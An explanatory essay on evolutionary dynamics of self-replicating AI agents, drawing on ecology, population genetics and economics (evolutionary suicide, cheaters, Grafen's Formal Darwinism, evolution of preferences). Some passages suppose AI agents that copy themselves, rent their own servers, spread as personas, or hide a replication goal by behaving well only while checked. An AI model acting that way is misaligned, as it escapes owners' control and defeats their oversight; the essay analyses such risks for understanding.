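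Cycles also arise in more familiar ecology, as in Dieckmann and Law's predator–prey model, where the predator hunts best when its prey is about its own size. The two body sizes settle for some parameter values, but for others they rise and fall forever as each species evolves in response to the other.

When many traits interact, the path may not even repeat. In *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution* (2014), Doebeli and Ispolatov found that chaotic paths are very common in a large class of models with many interacting traits. On such paths, populations that start almost alike end up far apart, so someone who knew the equations exactly but measured today's traits with a small error could predict only the next few replacements. It is unknown how often real traits interact strongly enough to produce chaos.

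### When the steps are large

Engineers can change an agent far more in one release than a typical mutation changes a bacterium. Invasion fitness still applies, because a rare type has a growth rate however different it is from the residents. But the selection gradient predicts that growth rate poorly when the change is large. In the competition model with residents at 1, the gradient predicts a growth rate of 0.025 for a mutant at 0.9, close to the true 0.028. For a design at −1, it predicts 0.5, but the true rate is 0.86.

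A large step may also produce coexistence at once. The design at −1 doesn't replace the residents at 1, because each type grows equally fast when it is rare among the other. Geritz and colleagues show that with small steps, one type can become two clearly distinct types only by first passing close to a branching point, but engineers can skip that stage by taking a large step. The two designs can coexist even when competition has a width of 3, although a design at 0 would then grow at 0.07 among them. Small-step theory predicts that a single type will win in that case, which is correct only if someone eventually builds the intermediate design.

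Large steps can also reach outcomes that small steps cannot. A company could release a Garden of Eden type in large numbers, and small variations would not displace it. In the model with three habitats, a set of three specialists is already stable at separations between 1.93 and 2.10, but a population that starts with one or two types cannot reach it by small steps. Releasing all three specialists together could establish them. Metz and Geritz note that if an optimization principle exists, steps of unrestricted size lead to the highest score. Small steps may stop short of it.

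In simulations by Geritz and colleagues, the theory's predictions held even though new mutants often arrived before the population had settled. The predictions were also fairly robust to larger mutations. Branching in fact requires steps of some finite size, because with infinitely small steps the population would approach the singular point without ever reaching it. But the simulated mutants were random variations on their parents, so the results are a poor guide to a process in which each new type may be a complete redesign.

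Metz and Geritz exclude key innovations from the theory, meaning changes that a fixed list of traits cannot describe. A new agent that copies twice as fast has a different value of a trait that the old agents also have. But if the old agents depend on their owners for hardware, a new agent that can earn money and rent its own servers changes which features of the environment limit its growth. A slope calculated from the old agents would not predict its success. To find its growth rate when rare, researchers would need a new model of that environment or a trial among the existing agents.

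## Selection that lowers average growth, numbers or survival

In the theory of small steps, each mutant that spreads does better than the type it replaces, but many such replacements can still leave a population growing more slowly, less numerous or more likely to go extinct. A famous theorem says that selection raises average growth, but it holds only under conditions that crowding and competition usually break.

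### Fisher's theorem and its conditions

Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, published his fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. For types that copy themselves exactly, it amounts to this: the average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the growth rates. The proof takes one line. By the replicator equation, a type's share x changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is its own growth rate and f̄ the average. If every f stays constant, then

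df̄/dt = Σ f·x(f − f̄) = Σ x(f − f̄)².

The second step holds because the differences from the average sum to zero when weighted by the shares. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the average cannot fall.

Suppose F and S agents have plenty of compute, so that F grows at 1.5 per day and S at 0.9. If each type makes up half the population, the average growth rate is 1.2. Each type is 0.3 away from the average, so the variance is 0.09 and the average rises by 0.09 per day each day. The rise slows as S becomes rare and ends at 1.5, when only F remains.

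The result requires that there be no mutation, because if some copies in a pure F population turned out to be S, the average would drop below 1.5. It also requires the growth rates to stay fixed while the shares change. Svensson and Connallon (2018), in *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, accordingly describe Fisher's result as the change in average fitness with the environment held constant. In organisms that reproduce sexually, the theorem counts only the part of the variance that parents reliably pass on.

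Fisher knew that average growth could not keep rising, since any population that lasts must have a long-run growth rate near zero. He supposed that undirected changes in the organism or its surroundings cause a "deterioration" of the environment that offsets the gains from selection. Dieckmann and Ferrière attribute the offset to the evolving population itself, because a type that has an advantage when rare loses it by becoming common. For example, when S replaces F on crowded machines, S's spread uses up the free compute that let it grow.

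### Average growth can fall

Sewall Wright was the first to note that selection can lower average fitness when success depends on which types are common. Svensson and Connallon split the change in average fitness into two terms. The first is Fisher's variance, which is never negative. The second is the average change in the types' growth rates as the mixture shifts, and average fitness falls when this term is negative enough to outweigh the first.

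Suppose restrained agents and grabbers share a server. Restrained agents grow at 3 per month among themselves and at 0 beside grabbers. Grabbers grow at 5 beside restrained agents and at 1 among themselves. If p is the grabbers' share and agents meet at random, restrained agents grow at 3(1 − p) and grabbers at 5 − 4p. Grabbers are therefore ahead by 2 − p, which is at least 1 at every mix. The average growth rate is

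3 − p − p²,

which falls steadily from 3 to 1 as the grabbers take over. Starting from 1 percent of the population, they need about six and a half months to reach 99 percent.

When the two types are equally common, the variance in growth rates alone would raise the average by 0.56 per month. But as grabbers spread, every agent has more of them as neighbours, which lowers the average by 1.31 per month, for a net fall of 0.75. Once grabbers have taken over, restrained agents cannot come back, because a lone one grows at 0 while the grabbers grow at 1. The fall does not depend on cycles or ties, since grabbers outgrow restrained agents at every mix. A score that ranked grabbers higher would correctly predict the winner.

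Average fitness can also rise and then fall during a single invasion, as in an example from Svensson and Connallon. In a version with numbers chosen to fit their conditions, type B always has a fitness of 0.8, while type A has a fitness of 1 when rare and loses 0.05 for every ten percentage points its share of the population grows. A spreads until it makes up 40 percent of the population, where its fitness is also 0.8. Average fitness rises from 0.8 to 0.82 when A reaches 20 percent, then falls back to 0.8.

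How often a successful mutant lowers average fitness depends on what mutants are like. Huang, Werner and Traulsen (2012), in *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness*, gave each mutant random payoffs for meeting its own type and the residents, and gave the residents a random payoff for meeting the mutant. Let θ be the chance that any one of these payoffs exceeds what residents get from each other. If θ is 0.1, one mutant in ten spreads, and about four fifths of those lower the average. With fixed growth rates, all of them would raise it. A rise and a fall are equally likely when θ is about 0.29, and a rise is more likely above that. These results assume that the payoffs are independent. If a type that does well against one opponent tends to do well against others, as seems likely for many traits, Huang and colleagues expect a result between theirs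 and Fisher's.

A lower average does not always mean a smaller population. Once crowding has brought growth back to zero, population size is a better measure of how a population is doing, and frequency dependence can increase it. Svensson and Connallon show that when two otherwise equal types compete less with each other than with their own kind, they settle at a larger total than either would reach alone. The total is twice as large if they use entirely different resources.

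### Smaller and smaller populations

Selection for competitive ability can reduce a population's numbers. Dieckmann and Ferrière give the example of trees, which get more light when they are taller than their neighbours. As the average height rises, each tree puts more into wood and less into seeds, but a short tree among them would do even worse. They credit the biologist J. B. S. Haldane with recognizing in 1932 that this could end in extinction.

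The ecologists Matsuda and Abrams turned the idea into a model in 1994. Suppose each extra unit of some competitive trait multiplies the harm an agent suffers from its rivals by e^−0.5, but also multiplies the number of agents the market supports by e^−0.3, a drop of about 26 percent. The advantage to the agent always outweighs the loss in numbers, so the trait increases without limit. A market that first supported 10,000 agents would support fewer than one when the trait reached 31.

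In the equations, the population shrinks forever and never reaches zero. Matsuda and Abrams called this "runaway evolution to self-extinction", but extinction would require chance events once few individuals are left. Dieckmann and Ferrière therefore call it evolutionary deterioration and keep the term evolutionary suicide for cases in which selection itself carries a population past the point where it can persist. In *Evolutionary suicide of prey*, Vitale and Kisdi (2018) trace the earliest example of suicide to another model that Matsuda and Abrams published in the same year as this one, in which prey evolve their foraging effort until the population dies out.

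### How the last invasion kills

Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, showed that evolutionary suicide can happen even in a population without age classes or separate habitats. Their model combines unequal competition with an Allee effect, in which individuals do worse when their population is too small, for instance because they cannot find mates.

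In a simplified version for software agents, the agents need partners to trade with. When there are n thousand agents, an agent with copying speed b makes bn/(1 + n) copies per day. It disappears at a rate of 1 + n per day, where the n comes from competition. An agent that puts no effort into competing has b = 6, and each unit of effort lowers b by 1. An agent that makes more effort than its neighbours is less affected by competition. With an advantage of 0.15 units, for example, its rate of disappearance from competition is 15 percent lower.

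| Effort | Copying speed b | Number of agents at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3,730 |
| 1 | 5 | 2,620 |
| 1.9 | 4.1 | 1,370 |
| 2.05 | 3.95 | 0 |

At every point in the table with a living population, a mutant that makes slightly more effort can invade. Among residents with an effort of 1.9, a mutant with an effort of 2.05 copies itself at 2.28 per day and disappears at 2.16 per day, so it grows at 0.12 per day. It also outgrows the residents whatever its share of the population. But a population needs an average copying speed of at least 4 to persist. Once mutants make up two thirds of the agents, the average falls below 4 and the population shrinks at any density. Even at the best possible density, a population of mutants alone would shrink at 0.025 per day, and the decline speeds up as partners become scarce. The old type cannot recover either, because it needs at least 730 agents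 around to sustain itself.

The mutant could invade because the residents supplied it with partners. Nothing about its growth when rare warned of the outcome.

### Why the collapse has to be sudden

In the example, more than 1,000 agents are still alive when the average copying speed is just above 4. If numbers had instead fallen smoothly to zero as effort approached 2, a mutant with an effort of 2.05 would have entered an almost empty environment. It could not have invaded, because a type that cannot persist by itself declines there. Dieckmann and Ferrière work this out for the simplest smooth decline, in which a mutant's growth rate depends only on how much further it is from the danger point than the residents are. In that case, selection moves the population away from extinction.

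Gyllenberg and Parvinen proved that evolutionary suicide requires an abrupt transition to extinction in a wide class of models without chance events. Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, found that the proof rests on an unstated assumption about the fitness of rare types, and that pathogens can evolve to extinction without an abrupt transition if their spread depends on the proportion of hosts infected. In another exception, modeled in *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, a predator evolves a broader diet until a competitor it had kept out can move in, which drives the predator extinct.

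Outside pressure can also create a point beyond which a population dies out. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a fishery model in which boats take a constant weight of fish each year. Selection favors fish that mature younger and smaller, but a population of small fish eventually cannot sustain the same catch and dies out.

### Extinction where selection maximizes a score

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) proved in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* that evolutionary suicide can occur even where selection maximizes a fixed score. This had come to seem impossible because the early examples of suicide all involved frequency dependence.

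Suppose agents earn their running costs from the users of an online marketplace. Let R be the number of users as a fraction of the most the site could attract. Each agent of a given type copies itself at rate aR and disappears at rate d, so the type needs R to be at least d/a to persist. As with free compute, the type with the lowest d/a wins every contest, and selection drives R down, as the pessimization principle predicts.

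Each agent also drives some users away. Users attract other users, but the site empties if R drops below a fifth. Let the per-head growth rate of the user base be proportional to

(1 − R)(R − 0.2) − n/10,000,

where n is the number of agents, and suppose that users come and go much faster than agents multiply. Agents that need R to be 0.8 then settle at 1,200. Agents that get by with 0.7 replace them and settle at 1,500, and the next to win, which need only 0.6, settle at 1,600.

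The site can support at most 1,600 agents. If a type that needs only 0.59 appears, it grows and pushes the total past that limit, and users then leave faster than new ones arrive at every value of R. The site empties and the agents disappear. Until the last invasion, each one had raised both the score and the number of agents, so a forecaster watching either would have seen steady improvement.

### Bacteria that cheat

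The best-known experimental counterpart comes from the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority turn into hardy spores and many of the rest die. Some mutants, which biologists call cheaters, make few or no spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

*Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* describes an experiment in which a cheater was mixed with normal cells at a ratio of 1 to 99 and the mixture was starved. The cheater produced about 25 percent of the living spores, so its ratio to normal cells rose to 1 to 3, a 33-fold gain. If it gained as much in a second round, it would make up about 92 percent of the spores, leaving few normal cells to exploit in the third. The gain would probably shrink as cheaters became common,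 which would slow their spread.

Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, followed mixtures of cheaters and normal cells through several cycles of starvation, spore formation and regrowth. Some cheater strains persisted alongside normal cells. In other mixtures the population crashed, and some populations died out altogether, including the cheaters. In these crashes, as in the models, a type that initially did better than its neighbours destroyed what it needed. The experiment tested only the last step of evolutionary suicide, because the researchers added existing cheaters instead of waiting for a series of small mutations to produce them.

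*The tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* proves that the same thing can happen in a well-stirred vessel with a constant flow of fresh nutrient. In its model, cooperators use part of their food to make a product that both types need for growth, while cheaters use all of theirs to reproduce. Without cheaters, cooperators can survive indefinitely if there is enough of the product at the start. If any cheaters are present, both types eventually die out.

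Real cheaters are often less successful. In the *rpoB* experiment, the cheater's large advantage disappeared against normal spore-formers with one altered gene. According to *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance and limits effects of a defector mutation*, a cheater may exploit the strain it came from but fail against cooperators that evolved elsewhere. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer found that cheaters generally gained less, or nothing, if the cells had grown on scarce food before they starved. A laboratory mixture of a cheater and its parent strain, grown on abundant food, may therefore be close to the worst case.

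### Fast yeast and efficient yeast

Yeast cells can ferment sugar, which is fast but yields only 2 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy currency, per molecule of glucose, or respire it, which is slower but yields about 32. According to the review *The tragedy of the commons in microbial populations* (2008), average fitness is highest if every cell uses sugar efficiently, but an individual reproduces fastest by consuming sugar as quickly as it can.

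Suppose an efficient cell takes in one unit of sugar per hour and grows at a rate of 0.3, while a fast cell takes in eight units and grows at 0.4. A given amount of sugar produces six times as many efficient cells as fast ones. But in a well-mixed flask all the cells share the sugar, so the fast cells' waste reduces the supply for every cell. A rare fast cell therefore still grows faster than its neighbours and spreads.

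MacLean and Gudelj (2006), in *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, grew together two yeast strains that differed in how they broke down glucose. Depending on how the environment varied in space and time, either one strain excluded the other or both persisted. The strain with the faster metabolism does not always win, because fast metabolism has drawbacks that change with cell density. These drawbacks can give each strain an advantage when it is rare.

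The trade-off between fast consumption and efficient growth depends on conditions. In the yeast strains studied in *“Ant” and “Grasshopper” Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, cells that consumed glucose faster produced less growth from it when glucose was limited, with a correlation of −0.74. The pattern disappeared when the researchers added results from a rich medium. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) found that yeast reached its highest numbers in a mix of cooperators and cheats rather than in a population of pure cooperators. According to The Scientist's *Cheating yeast help group*, one reason is that cooperators waste sugar when it is abundant and use it more efficiently after cheats have taken some.

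### What neighbours and relatives change

The efficient yeast would have the advantage if the sugar it saved went to its own descendants. When each colony starts from a single cell and has its own sugar, an efficient founder leaves six times as many cells as a fast one, provided the colonies have time to use up the sugar. Moving the cells to fresh plates after a few hours would make speed matter most again.

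What counts is how much more often individuals meet their own type than chance would predict. Biologists call a measure of this relatedness. Suppose that each agent on the server meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random agent. Grabbers then outgrow restrained agents by

(1 − r)(2 − p) − 2r.

If r is below one third, this is positive at every mix and grabbers take over as before. If r is above one half, it is negative at every mix, so restrained agents win and average growth stays at 3. If r is between one third and one half, each type can invade the other. At r = 0.4, the population settles at two thirds grabbers, and both types grow at 1.8 per month.

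In bacteria, small founding groups can produce this kind of sorting. If 10 percent of cells are cheaters, a group of five random cells has a 59 percent chance of containing none, while a group of 100 has almost no chance. *Spontaneous nongenetic variation of group size creates cheater-free groups of social microbes* describes how such groups can form in *Myxococcus*. Groups without cheaters leave more spores, which works against cheaters across the whole population even though they outcompete other cells within each mixed group.

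Spatial structure does not guarantee survival, partly because movement can evolve too. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a model of altruists that live among relatives. When individuals move a lot, the population needs a high level of altruism to persist, but the same movement lets slightly less altruistic types invade until the population dies out. In another model, the species lives in many separate patches, and small local groups survive only if newcomers keep arriving. Travel is risky, so selection favours staying put. The patches then receive fewer and fewer newcomers, and eventually the whole population dies out.

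## Whether a lineage that copies well consists of agents that want copies

The models so far describe how fast agents copy and how fast they are lost, but not what any of them is trying to do. Concluding that selection will produce agents that want to multiply requires a further argument, which usually has three steps: selection favours some behaviour, that behaviour maximizes the replication of the agents that show it, and agents that behave in this way have replication as their goal.

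The claim that selection favours some behaviour is the easiest to defend, because heritable differences in copying are enough to make some behaviours spread. But a behaviour can become common without being favoured itself. If the agents that find cheap servers also happen to write long log files, that habit will spread too. Selection also doesn't require anyone to want anything. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems replicate when people deploy them or train new models on their outputs, and that this need not involve any intention to reproduce.

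Biologists have argued for decades about whether selection makes organisms behave like maximizers, and economists have studied which goals selection would favour in creatures that have goals.

### Treating an organism as if it had a goal

Ecologists often ask what an animal would do if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible, and then check whether it does that. The biologist Alan Grafen calls this the "individual as maximizing agent" analogy. It assumes that selection tends to leave organisms with the traits that a rational maximizer would choose. It does not require the organism to reason, so ecologists can also apply it to plants.

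Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates the claim that individuals act like fitness maximizers from the claim that selection maximizes a population's average fitness. When grabbers take over a server they share with restrained agents, average growth falls from 3 to 1 per month, yet each grabber grows faster than it would by holding back, whoever its neighbour is. Each one is making the best reply to the others, as at any ESS, so it acts like a maximizer.

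The claim about individuals has exceptions too. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist it, people with two copies have anaemia, and people with none are vulnerable. Selection keeps the gene at an intermediate frequency, and parents go on having children of all three kinds, so many people lack the fittest trait. Peter Hammerstein compares such a state to a temporary stop on a streetcar line. A later mutation might give everyone resistance without anaemia, and evolution reaches its final stop only when no improvement of that sort remains. Birch answers that theory alone cannot tell us whether evolution gets that far, because the environment has to stay the same for long enough and the genes have to be malleable enough.

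Agents that copy themselves exactly do not mix their traits with a partner's, so they avoid the sickle-cell problem. They still face the problems that come from depending on one another.

### What Grafen proved

Grafen set out to put the analogy on a mathematical footing, in a project he calls Formal Darwinism. On one side he places the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. With unbiased inheritance it reads

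Δp̄ = Cov(w, p)/w̄,

where w is the number of offspring an individual leaves, p is a score for some trait that offspring inherit, and a bar marks an average. In the example of 90 type A agents that make two copies a week and 10 type B agents that make three, let p be 1 for B and 0 for A. The covariance is 0.09 and the average w is 2.1, so B's share rises by 0.043, from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

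On the other side, Grafen places an optimization programme, which economists use to describe rational choice. It consists of a set of available strategies and a quantity to maximize. He proved four links between the two sides, taking an individual's expected fitness relative to the average as the quantity to maximize.

- If every individual acts optimally, selection changes nothing, and no available alternative would be favoured if it appeared.
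- If all fall short equally, selection changes nothing for now, but some alternative would be favoured.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with success.
- If selection changes nothing and no alternative would be favoured, every individual is acting optimally.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair, and that all individuals face the same problem with the same options. The original 2002 version also excludes social interactions and frequency dependence. Grafen extended the proofs to social interactions in 2006 by making inclusive fitness the quantity that individuals maximize. Andy Gardner and John Welch later proposed handling frequency dependence by counting the rest of the population as part of the environment. A strategy can then be optimal in one generation but not the next, because the population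 has changed.

Birch accepts the links as mathematics but denies that they show selection leads to maximizing individuals. The links describe a state in which there is nothing for selection to act on, which is different from a stable equilibrium. The sickle-cell population is stable, yet selection would favour a better gene if one appeared. Conversely, if every member of a population has one copy of each of two versions of a gene, and this combination is the best possible, then everyone is optimal, but only half of the offspring have the combination after one round of random mating.

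Birch also objects that the links don't show where a population is heading. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, the Price equation holds at each step and some alternative is always better than the current type, but the population gets no closer to an optimum. Grafen has pointed out several of the difficult cases himself, but in 2014 he still wrote that there is "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximization", which Birch thinks overstates what the links imply.

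Agents that copy exactly come closer to acting as if they wanted copies, because at an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) no member of the population would have grown faster as any other available type. But a population may never reach an ESS, and the available types include only designs that someone or something has produced.

Birch suggests that if a trait looks optimal, biologists can infer that the special conditions for maximization held in its past, and then test that inference. This works for animals that already exist, but people who forecast the behaviour of future AI lineages have no observed traits to reason back from.

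In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Samir Okasha adds that treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if its traits serve one overall goal, which he calls unity of purpose. The yeast that lost to its ancestors lacked this, because selection among the viruses inside the cells did not favour whatever was best for the cell. An AI agent could have the same problem, since its model weights, instructions and stored memory can each be copied without the others. A set of instructions that spreads from model to model might gain from behaviour that gets the models deleted.

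### Own copies and the lineage's copies

Even where selection maximizes something, that quantity may not be the number of copies an individual makes. In *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015) modelled a population divided into local groups, whose members earn material payoffs from one another that determine their survival and reproduction. They asked whether individuals in a population that no mutant can invade would seem to be pursuing some ordinary goal.

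"Does Evolution Lead to Maximizing Behavior?" concludes that, in general, there is no simple goal that individuals act as if they were maximizing. Selection maximizes invasion fitness, which measures a lineage's success over many generations and does not translate into a quantity that one individual could pursue in its own lifetime. However, when selection is weak, meaning that the competing types differ only slightly in success, individuals act as if they were maximizing a weighted sum of their own payoff, the payoff their group would receive if everyone did the same, and the difference between their payoff and their neighbours'.

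If agents meet their own type often enough, restrained agents outgrow grabbers at every mix of the two, even though a grabber always grows faster than a restrained agent would beside the same neighbour. An agent that wanted as many copies of itself as possible, and took its neighbour's behaviour as given, would grab, and its lineage would lose. An agent that counted its neighbours' copies as equal to its own would hold back, because when it grabs from a restrained neighbour, it gains 2 and its neighbour loses 3. So the goal that does well here includes neighbours' copies as well as the agent's own.

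Shared risks can also let a lineage copy well even if its agents don't want copies. In Lo and Zhao's model, each AI instance either helps people and copies itself less, or uses everything it has to replicate. Instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit them all. After a failure, people may choose to restore the instances that helped them.

Suppose a self-directed instance leaves two copies in an ordinary month and a helpful one leaves one. Each month there is a one-in-four chance that the shared system fails. If it does, people restore only the helpful instances, which leave one copy each. A self-directed instance averages 1.5 copies a month and a helpful one averages 1. An agent that wanted the most copies on average would therefore never help, and the first failure would wipe out a lineage of such agents. A lineage that always helps stays the same size.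 The fastest-growing lineage is one in which each instance helps with probability one half. It multiplies by 1.5 in ordinary months and halves in a failure, so it grows about 1.7-fold over three ordinary months and one failure.

The mixture can spread even if no instance in this lineage cares about people or about copies. Lo and Zhao stress that the advantage of helping depends on people restoring the right instances and on the lineage being unable to restore itself. If people restored both kinds equally, helping would only be a disadvantage. A lineage could also help enough to protect itself but not enough for humans to survive.

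### One behaviour, several goals

Even if the agents in a population make as many copies as they can, concluding that they want copies requires a further inference. Hendrycks makes this inference when he moves from traits that aid propagation to the drives and goals of future agents.

Three agent designs might run on machines with spare compute and plenty of paid work. One wants as many copies of itself as possible. Another wants to finish as many jobs as possible, and more copies finish more jobs. The third follows a fixed rule to start a copy whenever the machine reports spare compute. All three start copies at every opportunity, so an observer could not tell them apart. The table shows what each would do if conditions changed.

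| Design | Plenty of work | Work runs out | Machines stop reporting free compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants copies | Copies | Goes on copying | Looks for another way to find room |
| Wants finished jobs | Copies | Stops copying | Looks for another way if work is waiting |
| Follows the rule | Copies | Goes on copying | Stops copying |

Selection does not favor any of these designs over the others either, while conditions stay the same. Designs that do the same things in the same environment, using the same resources, have the same growth rate, so none of them can invade the others. Which one is common depends on which appeared first and on luck.

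A change in conditions doesn't always reveal an agent's goal. Suppose owners start deleting any agent that copies itself when no work is waiting. An agent that wants copies and understands the new policy will stop doing this while it expects to be caught. It then behaves like the agent that wants finished jobs, and its different goal shows only when nobody is checking.

Selection can favor a fixed rule over planning if planning how to copy takes even a little more compute, because the planner then copies more slowly. Suppose a planner is otherwise like an S agent but copies 2 percent more slowly. Among S residents, which leave a tenth of the compute free, its numbers fall by 0.2 percent per day and halve in about a year. In a stable environment, selection would slowly replace agents that plan their copying with agents that copy by a fixed rule.

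### When rivals can see what an agent wants

Economists also study selection among individuals that have goals and pursue them rationally, an approach Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Individuals choose whatever best serves their own preferences, but how many descendants they leave depends on their material payoffs. Preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common, though the individuals who have them may not be trying to maximize their payoffs.

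A lineage that copies well may consist of agents that want something other than copies, such as revenge. Once an agent has been robbed, hitting back leaves it worse off and recovers nothing, so an agent that cared only about its payoff would not retaliate. Thieves who knew this would choose it as a victim and avoid an agent known to enjoy revenge. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Guth, 1995) shows in a model that mutants with an incentive to return harm for harm can reproduce more successfully, even though the damage is already done when they respond.

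A game from Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, allows a full calculation. Two agents sell similar services. If one commits x units of capacity and its rival commits y, the first earns

31 − x − 0.8y

for each unit it commits. Agents spend their earnings on copies, so the type that earns more spreads. A maximizer chooses the capacity that earns the most. An enthusiast acts as if each unit were worth 4 more than it earns, perhaps because it likes the work.

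Two maximizers each commit 11.1 units and earn 123. If a maximizer meets an enthusiast and each can see what the other wants, the enthusiast commits 13.5 units. The maximizer's best response is to cut back to 10.1, which leaves more of the market to the enthusiast. The enthusiast earns 127 and the maximizer 102. Two enthusiasts each commit 12.5 units and earn 106. An enthusiast earns more than a maximizer would against either kind of rival, so enthusiasts take over, although they end up earning less than the maximizers did.

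If the agents cannot see each other's goals and know only how common each type is, a rival can no longer cut back in response to a particular enthusiast. The enthusiast commits two units more than a maximizer would in its place, and so earns exactly 4 less, whatever the mix of types.

| Agent | Visible goals, rival a maximizer | Visible goals, rival an enthusiast | Hidden goals, almost all maximizers | Hidden goals, almost all enthusiasts |
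|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 123 | 102 | 123 | 110 |
| Enthusiast | 127 | 106 | 119 | 106 |

With visible goals the enthusiast does better in every column, and with hidden goals the maximizer does.

Heifetz and colleagues proved that the result for visible goals is typical. In almost every game of the kind they study, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goal, some degree of distortion raises the player's payoff. Depending on the game, a little altruism or a little spite may help, but not both. Selection for higher payoffs therefore never produces a population of pure payoff maximizers in these games.

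A maximizer is at the top of its payoff curve, where the curve is flat, so a small distortion of its goals barely lowers its payoff, while the rival's response changes in proportion to the distortion. In the example, an enthusiast that overvalues each unit by 1 instead of 4 loses only 0.25 when its goals are hidden and gains 1.9 against a maximizer when they are visible. This mild enthusiast can invade a population of maximizers if about 12 percent of meetings reveal the agents' goals. The enthusiast that overvalues each unit by 4 needs about 47 percent.

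The theorem covers games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and settle on a choice inside that range. It does not cover choices between a few fixed options, though related results exist for some of those games. It also applies only when the agents affect one another. If the 0.8 in the example were zero, no distortion would benefit an agent. Heifetz and colleagues also studied this game when agents have a blurred view of their rival's goals. If the blur is limited, and the starting range of biases is bounded and wide enough, evolution still settles on one positive bias, which is 4 with these numbers. They have no general theorem for blurred views, because such games usually have many equilibria and nothing picks out one of them.

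Several economists have proved that maximizing one's payoff is evolutionarily stable when goals are completely unobservable. How much observation it takes to upset this result depends on how accurately agents see each other's goals. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both use an old protocol, 2 each if both use a new one, and nothing if they differ. Everyone using the old protocol is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any agent that switches alone does worse. Now suppose that in one meeting in a hundred, agents see each other's goals perfectly. Mutants that use the new protocol only when they recognize each other never do worse than the residents and sometimes do better. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found in 2007 that even very rare observation of this kind can destabilize a strict equilibrium.

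Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that this no longer happens if the signal is almost uninformative, however often agents receive it. In the example, trying the new protocol is worthwhile only if the partner has more than a one-third chance of trying it too, and a vague hint about a rare type cannot raise the chance that high. Both cases could occur with software agents. Reading another agent's instructions might reveal its goals almost perfectly, while watching it work for a minute would give only a hint.

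Heifetz and colleagues note that the same theorem applies to delegates. An owner who cares only about earnings can earn more by sending an agent that cares about something else, if rivals can see what the agent cares about. A company that competes through AI agents would then have a commercial reason not to give them its own goal.

The result for hidden goals doesn't quite justify inferring that agents want copies either. It assumes that every agent pursues some goal rationally, and that selection favours those whose choices earn the most. An agent that made the same choices out of habit would earn just as much.

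### The case for agents that want copies

The better argument for expecting explicit replication goals is that environments change. A fixed rule works only in conditions like those in which it spread. If the machines stop reporting free compute, agents whose rule depends on those reports stop copying, while an agent that plans how to copy itself finds another way.

The advantage can be large enough to outweigh the slowdown from planning. Suppose that updates to the machines sometimes disrupt the S agents' routine, so that they copy at half speed until someone repairs it, while the planner that copies 2 percent more slowly than S agents works around the problem. If the free share of compute stays about the same, the planner wins when disruptions take up more than 4 percent of the time. Disruptions would probably leave more compute free, because S agents would be copying less, and that would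 help the planner further.

So far this favours planning, whatever the plan is for. An agent that wants to finish jobs would also look for a way round the disruption, because it needs copies to do the work. Wanting copies has an advantage of its own only when other goals stop leading to copies, as might happen if work ran out or customers came to prefer one careful agent to many. Any other goal is likely to fail in this way in some environment, while the goal of having copies would always direct an agent towards copying. If agents that want copies arise at all, selection could bring the surviving goals closer to replication over a long enough history with enough different shocks.

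It is unclear how long selection would take to produce agents that want copies of themselves. Humans, the one natural example of very capable planners, are only weak evidence that it would. They can plan across decades and understand how reproduction works, yet many use contraception and choose to have few or no children. Selection gave people desires that usually led to children in past environments. Contraception is recent, so selection may have had too little time to respond. But for AI agents to want copies, selection would have to do quickly what it has not done in humans, or the goal would have to come from somewhere else, such as training.

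The argument also assumes that others can't detect an agent's goal. If owners or rivals can recognize agents that want copies and block them, the flexibility may not be worth its drawbacks. An agent may know what would lead to more copies and still be unable to do it when everyone else is acting on the same knowledge. And as the example of the shared failures showed, an agent can pursue its own copies accurately and still belong to a lineage that dies out. The long-run growth of the lineage is the goal that would always match what selection favors, but it is much harder for a single agent to estimate than the number of copies it has made.

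### Personas that spread themselves

Some writers on AI safety have recently applied the argument for flexible agents to AI personas, the characters a language model takes on when it runs an agent's instruction files and stored history. A persona may get its files copied elsewhere, and the files change along the way.

These writers expect personas to be unusual among replicators because two processes would help them spread. The agents pursue goals by solving problems and working round obstacles, and selection favours the ones that spread. The writers argue that personas would, over time, become both better at spreading and more inclined to do it, within the limits of the underlying models. An agent could also use its intelligence to redesign itself to spread better, much as human culture has sped up human adaptation.

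Ordinary selection can strengthen a lineage's tendency to spread, as it could in a computer virus that copied itself with errors. Intelligent redesign requires more, because an agent will use its intelligence to spread only if spreading serves something it already wants, which could be almost anything. A persona that wants to be useful to as many people as possible has a reason to spread, and so does one that wants its ideas to survive. Selection among such personas could strengthen whichever goals copying serves without making them want copies for their own sake.

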